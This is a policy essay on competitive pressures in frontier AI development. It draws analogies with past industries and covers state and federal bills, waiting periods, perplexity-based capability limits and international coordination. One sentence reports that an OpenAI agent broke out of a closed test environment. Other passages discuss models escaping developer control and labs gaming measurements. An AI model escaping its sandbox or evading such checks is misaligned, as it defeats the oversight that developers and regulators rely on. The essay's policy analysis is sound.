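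A firm loses the most business when it holds to a standard alone, so a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is the hardest kind to keep. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across frontier AI development, much as SC Johnson asked for a packaging law that would also bind its competitors. Having dropped its promise, Anthropic is freer to keep going when it has doubts, though this does not show that it weakened the safeguards on any particular model.

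Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. If several labs had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax their standards. But the clause might also discourage that first release. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back partly because it knows that the other would respond to a breach by racing.

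Labs' support for a joint slowdown is harder to interpret. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed Amodei's call. Companies that felt trapped in a race and feared its outcome would likely do this. But critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A company also gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown that does not yet bind it.

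### Whether there is a race to win

Politicians often use "AI race" to mean a contest that either the United States or China will win. Arbel and Tokson argue that this contest has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon. They also think that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed little about how the model worked, but competitors could now see that training a model to reason at length was effective. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

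Alexander makes a similar argument in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford grew rich, but electricity and cars did not give their country permanent dominance, and every developed country now has both. The exception would be an AI that improved itself so quickly that a lead of a few months became decisive. But Alexander argues that people would then have no time to correct the system's mistakes, so they would need to worry more about alignment, or making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

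These arguments are strong against the idea that a country must win at any cost, but weaker against the idea of a race to the bottom, which needs no finish line. The loudness war had none, and high-speed traders make money from leads of a few microseconds. If customers switch between AI models as easily as Arbel and Tokson suggest, no lab can keep a lead for long, but a lab that delays a release may lose business quickly.

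Countries have sometimes raced because they were mistaken about the other side. *Are you really in a race?* describes how scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany decided against a full-scale programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s American officials expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme, partly because it wrongly assumed that the United States was secretly keeping one.

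The essay selects cases in which fear was exaggerated, although it acknowledges that people have also underestimated their rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. AI companies also have better evidence that their rivals exist, because they can buy one another's products. They are more likely to be wrong about how good a rival's unreleased models are, or about whether a foreign government is planning a crash programme.

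People who want the United States to move fast argue that falling behind would be dangerous even if the race never ends. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that a country that lags in AI would fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically. Arbel and Tokson themselves accept that a system far more capable than any human could bring enormous strategic advantages.

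The fear of a German atomic bomb shows why this argument is worth taking seriously. German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, and nobody in 1939 could have known that their government would not pursue a weapon. Even a brief German monopoly on the bomb might have been disastrous for Germany's enemies. A small chance of such an outcome can justify an expensive effort to avoid it, and a safety-minded AI lab can reason the same way about a careless competitor.

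A lead in AI is useful only if the leader can control what it has built. Unlike an atomic bomb, a badly aligned military AI might act against the country that deployed it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has nevertheless argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

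## Which of these remedies are being tried on AI

Most of the remedies from other industries now have a counterpart for AI, but few of these are in force. The laws that bind frontier labs mainly require them to publish their precautions, test their models and report accidents. Proposals to limit how fast the labs build are newer, and none had become law by early December 2026.

### Laws in force

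California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at frontier labs, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what a leading lab might gain from an early release.

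The European Union's AI Act requires more of companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that such duties raise the minimum safety standard for every lab at once. The duties also apply to foreign companies with European customers, as Britain's load line applied to foreign ships in British ports. The Act is much less clear about models that a lab keeps for its own research.

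Both laws use the amount of computation in training to decide which models they cover. California set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Better training methods undermined this threshold in about a year, whereas inflation took decades to erode the value of Oregon's five-cent bottle deposit.

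### Proposals to slow the labs down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that labs must slow down. A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes its provisions. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model. Other evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it.

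Amodei also wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A lab would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily.

Such a wait reduces the reward for being slightly ahead, as a batch auction does in share trading. Suppose a lab needs 240 days to build its next model using its current AI, but only 120 using the model it has just finished. During a 90-day wait, it works at the old speed and completes three-eighths of the job. It then finishes the rest in 75 days using the new model, for a total of 165 days. The second row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which AI has become far more useful to researchers and the new model cuts the job from 120 days to 40.

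| Days needed to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model cuts the work from 240 days to 120 | 120 | 127 | 165 |
| New model cuts the work from 120 days to 40 | 40 | 49 | 100 |

The 90-day wait adds 45 days in the first case. In the second, it adds 60 days and makes the job two and a half times as long. The wait therefore slows development most when AI is speeding development up most. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait delays it little in either case, which may be why the company could adopt it alone.

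In early December, California legislators introduced a bill, SB 27, that combines a waiting period with a cap on the share of computing power a large lab may devote to frontier research. Both would start on 1 April 2027. The bill does not yet set the length of the wait or the level of the cap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They think it could, "quite optimistically", delay dangerous systems by a year or so.

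They also find several ways around the cap. The limits cover only models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so a lab could do its research with smaller models, and better methods are making these as good as older large ones. California's first ban on plastic bags had a similar gap, which let shops switch to thicker bags. A lab could also leave research to start-ups that use its models and then benefit from the results. Independent checks on the labs' reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state would rely on the labs' own figures, and each lab could choose how to measure its computing power.

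### The leaked bill

Anthropic had earlier proposed a milder bill to Congress. Politico obtained a confidential draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

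Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition may not be enough, because an evaluator who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, much as Danish vets had a reason to prescribe the antibiotics they sold.

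Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They objected that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to prove the danger in court. Such proof can take a very long time, as the stalled 1977 proposals on antibiotics in American animal feed showed. If a lab had to prove that its model was safe, delay would harm the lab rather than the public.

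TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies". But Amodei's November outline is stricter, because it would license the outside testers and let the government stop training too.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic later promised to rewrite that wording. A Senate draft from September would do the same, and would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). One national rule would be simpler for the labs, but it would prevent California from setting a higher standard that others later copy, as happened with car exhaust.

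Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house, so a federal law before 2029 probably depends on Republican support.

### The charge of regulatory capture

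David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that a large lab can absorb the fixed costs of testing and paperwork, but a company with many small custom models cannot.

The strength of Sacks's objection depends on whom a law covers. SB 27 applies only to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year. If compliance cost $20 million, that would be less than 2 per cent of such a company's research budget. The same cost would take 40 per cent of a start-up's $50 million budget, but the start-up would be exempt, so SB 27 would restrain only the biggest companies. The objection is much stronger against a rule requiring a licence for every model. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models,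 especially ones that users can download and alter.

Some people who aren't allies of the industry also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The details of a regulation can favor one company. Because Diamond Match held the patent on a substitute for white phosphorus, a tax on white phosphorus could have given it a monopoly.

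Sacks has also said that labs can slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Two labs say they have. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September because one of its agents had broken out of a closed test environment. Anthropic says it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. But these delays were short and voluntary, and neither prevents a competitor from using the time to catch up.

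### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leading labs signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards.

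The accord has no penalties for a company that breaks it. VandeHei and Allen wrote in December that there had been no new laws and "no real enforcement" since Amodei's September essay. A company that missed the deadline would get bad publicity, and the administration might show its displeasure in other ways. The plastics pledges were also publicized, and many signatories missed their targets.

Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems instead of emissions, with no noticeable effect on pollution. Similarly, an auditor who checks only that an AI lab has a safety team and a written policy could pass a lab that cut its tests short. It would be more useful to check how long the lab tested each model, what it found and whether it released the model anyway.

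Embedded evaluators are more promising because they can watch the work. Anthropic has started working with some, and Amodei says the accord advocates similar steps across the industry. The closest counterpart to these evaluators is the nuclear operators' institute, whose inspectors were backed by an insurer and a regulator. If an AI evaluator's warning were ignored today, no one would have the power to close the laboratory.

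The accord may still be useful if it produces good records. Denmark could limit antibiotics on each farm only because it already had a register of prescriptions. SB 27 would similarly require labs to publish reports on what their models can do, how they divide their computing power and how much their employees think AI speeds up the work.

### A limit based on prediction

Labs that agree on a limit also need an agreed way to measure it. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. They present limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* as a way to preserve human control. Labs could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

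OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a passage it has not seen and gives a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the fragment that really came next, then over $N$ fragments

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{loss}}$$

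A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, a perplexity of roughly 2.7. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of roughly 2.1.

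Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures in November, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss a far better guide to a model's abilities than the amount of computation used in training, which is the measure current laws rely on. But Kaplan also gives three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone.

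Loss fails to measure much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, labs use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can greatly improve its reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that The Rupture Brief quotes from Kaplan's post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that by OpenAI's own figures, pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If labs had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score, the limit would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

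Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates this gap for open-weight models that reason before they answer. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If that holds for the leading labs, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because labs under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

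Kaplan expects the same response and thinks it could be dangerous, because labs would turn to more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), agrees that more reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse. The labs would be acting like fishermen who fit bigger engines to get around a limit on boat size, but the labs' substitute may also be less safe than what it replaces.

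The measure is also easy to game. Under a cap, labs would want their models to score poorly on it, and Kaplan says a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the model it eventually builds. Even without gaming, scores from different labs may not be comparable. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 300. A lab that divides the page into 300 fragments reports a loss of 1.0 per fragment, and one that divides it into 400 reports 0.75. Measuring loss per character would solve that problem, but each lab also tests its models on its own private code.

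Streaming services could turn loud records down because they had a published formula and measured every recording themselves. An AI limit would similarly need an outside body to test every model on the same hidden text, along with separate tests of the finished model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it, though Kaplan's post mentions outside evaluators. The companies are closer to agreeing on how to measure models than on who should do it.

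### Open-weight models and foreign labs

According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. A country that slows its own labs by several months could therefore lose its public lead, though its labs may have stronger unreleased models.

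The gap might not close as fast as that suggests. Followers learn from the leaders' products and sometimes train their own models on the answers those products give, so slowing the leaders would probably slow the followers too. But a lab outside the United States that reached the frontier would have no reason to follow American limits, and once it published its model, no government could withdraw it.

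Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with pressure abroad. The United States would block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres, and prevent them from copying American models. Chips are physical goods that customs officers can identify, which is one of the advantages that made the ozone treaty's trade ban workable.

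A country could escape the ozone treaty's trade ban by joining the treaty. Amodei, however, wants to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If China cannot get the chips either way, the controls give it no reason to accept limits. The controls may slow its labs, but they also give it a strong reason to make its own chips. To work as the trade ban did, they would have to ease once China accepted limits that others could verify. Many American politicians would see that as giving up a military advantage.

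Restricting access to markets is a gentler form of pressure. The EU or the United States could refuse to let a company sell AI services unless it met their rules, much as European ports turn away dangerous ships. This could work well on a company that wants to sell to banks or hospitals, but it would do little about a free model that anyone can download from a foreign server. Inspectors can test such a model more thoroughly than a closed one, but the test comes too late to stop its spread. Inspectors also can't easily tell from a finished model whether its developer took precautions during training, just as testing an electronic part could not show whether the factory had cleaned it with CFCs.

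The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea.

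The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it has the right members. But it works by consensus, a rule that has let a few countries block the plastics treaty, and the proposal contains no penalty for a country that stays out. Because so few countries are at the frontier of AI, a small agreement might be enough. If the United States and China each made their limits conditional on the other's, neither would have to act alone, provided that each could verify the other's compliance.

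### Cooperation and competition law

Labs could agree on standards among themselves, but they worry that this would break competition law. Anthropic asked the American government for guidance on this in 2024. Felstead argues that the fear may deter useful cooperation even if the law would allow it.

AI labs already cooperate in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. Felstead finds few public details of how that arrangement works. Labs could also share reports of accidents, pool computing power for safety tests, or agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold.

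These carry different legal risks. An exchange of accident reports need not affect prices or what customers can buy. A joint pause restricts output, as a cartel does, and would leave customers fewer new models to choose from. The German carmakers' agreement on diesel exhaust shows that companies can also use technical cooperation to avoid competing on safety. Felstead wants Congress or the competition agencies to create safe harbours that would protect defined kinds of safety cooperation from prosecution. A legal limit on every lab would avoid the problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

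### Insurance and the courts

Labs could also insure one another, as American nuclear operators do. Suppose five labs share all damages equally, and one of them saves $50 million by cutting its tests, which adds a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. The expected damage is $100 million, so a lab that had to pay it all would keep testing. In the pool, the lab's expected share is only $20 million, so it gains $30 million by cutting the tests.

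A mutual insurer therefore makes carelessness more attractive unless it inspects its members and charges careless ones more. The nuclear institute's grades serve this purpose for power plants. Federal law also makes nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident, but nobody knows how courts would divide the blame for harm done with an AI model. An insurer would also have few past claims to base its prices on, and the worst accidents could cost more than all the labs are worth.

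Some campaigners have gone to court without waiting for an accident. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

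If the court issued an order against all five companies, none of them would have to act alone, but the order would not bind foreign labs. The court would also have to act on a harm that is still a prediction. If the suit turns executives' warnings into evidence against them, their lawyers may advise them to say less. Companies that published their plastic use complained of being similarly penalized for openness, since they drew more criticism than companies that published nothing.

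### Whether a lab can race and reform at once

Anthropic builds some of the most capable models while asking for limits on them. Amodei defends this as a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. Amodei says new employees help by telling the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in these practices.

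This can work where the people choosing can see the difference, as shoppers could with antibiotic-free chicken. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's own account, and job candidates cannot see everything that matters. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

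The accusation describes Anthropic's position fairly, but it does not show whether the company is sincere. In the ten-firm model, every firm would vote for the rule, but each gains by lowering its standard until the rule exists. A lab that races while asking for limits may be in that position. It may also be enjoying both the profits of the race and a reputation as a reformer. DuPont's promises about CFCs were a poor guide to its conduct for more than a decade.

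A company's support for a measure is better evidence when the terms are specific and expensive. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. Its leaked bill would have made it hard for the government to block a model, while its chief executive's later outline would give regulators much more power. The delay to its next model presumably cost the company money, but it has not said how much. SB 27 will be a clearer test once legislators set the length of the wait and the size of the cap.

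### Where the analogies fail

AI is changing much faster than the industries in which these remedies worked. The Alaskan council debated access to its fishery for 14 years, and Parliament made the load line compulsory but took another 18 years to fix its position. Lifland and colleagues fear that SB 27, which takes effect in April 2027, could already come too late. One member of their group sees a 50% chance that AI will outperform human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. These forecasters have long expected rapid progress, but a law that takes a decade would probably still end up regulating technology that was no longer in use.

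People also disagree about the harm from AI, which can't yet be observed in the way that doctors could examine a match worker's jaw or scientists could measure the ozone over Antarctica. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average put the chance that competition between AI developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent. The definition of catastrophe was broad and included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri, Graham and colleagues stress that the figure reports beliefs and not a measured frequency. Sacks, by contrast, told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The nuclear, chemical and clothing industries all acted after a disaster, and the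 disagreement about AI may also last until the kind of disaster that the rules are meant to prevent.

Match makers could switch to another form of phosphorus, and customers hardly noticed. No one yet sells an equally capable AI that is known to be safe, so a limit today means doing without some of what the technology could do. That loss may be temporary. CFC makers found substitutes after a treaty created a market for them. OpenAI's proposal could have a similar effect, since a lab would have to learn how to monitor its models before it could pass the next limit, which would give it a strong reason to do safety research.

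The first to build powerful AI may also gain a lasting advantage. In earlier races, a halibut boat that lost one opening could fish in the next, and no record label expected a single loud song to end the competition. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states "must not" build powerful AI first. People who believe the winner will hold lasting power over everyone else will break almost any agreement if they think their rivals are about to win. Fines and inspections designed for ordinary profits may not deter them, so a rule that makes a short lead less valuable, such as the waiting period, could matter more than its modest length suggests.

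Other features make AI easier to regulate than most of the earlier cases. Only six companies made the December commitments, whereas the Alaskan halibut fleet had more than 3,000 boats and Denmark had 13,500 pig farmers. The largest labs also depend on enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. After that public endorsement, each would find it awkward to oppose a law that held the other three to the same pace.
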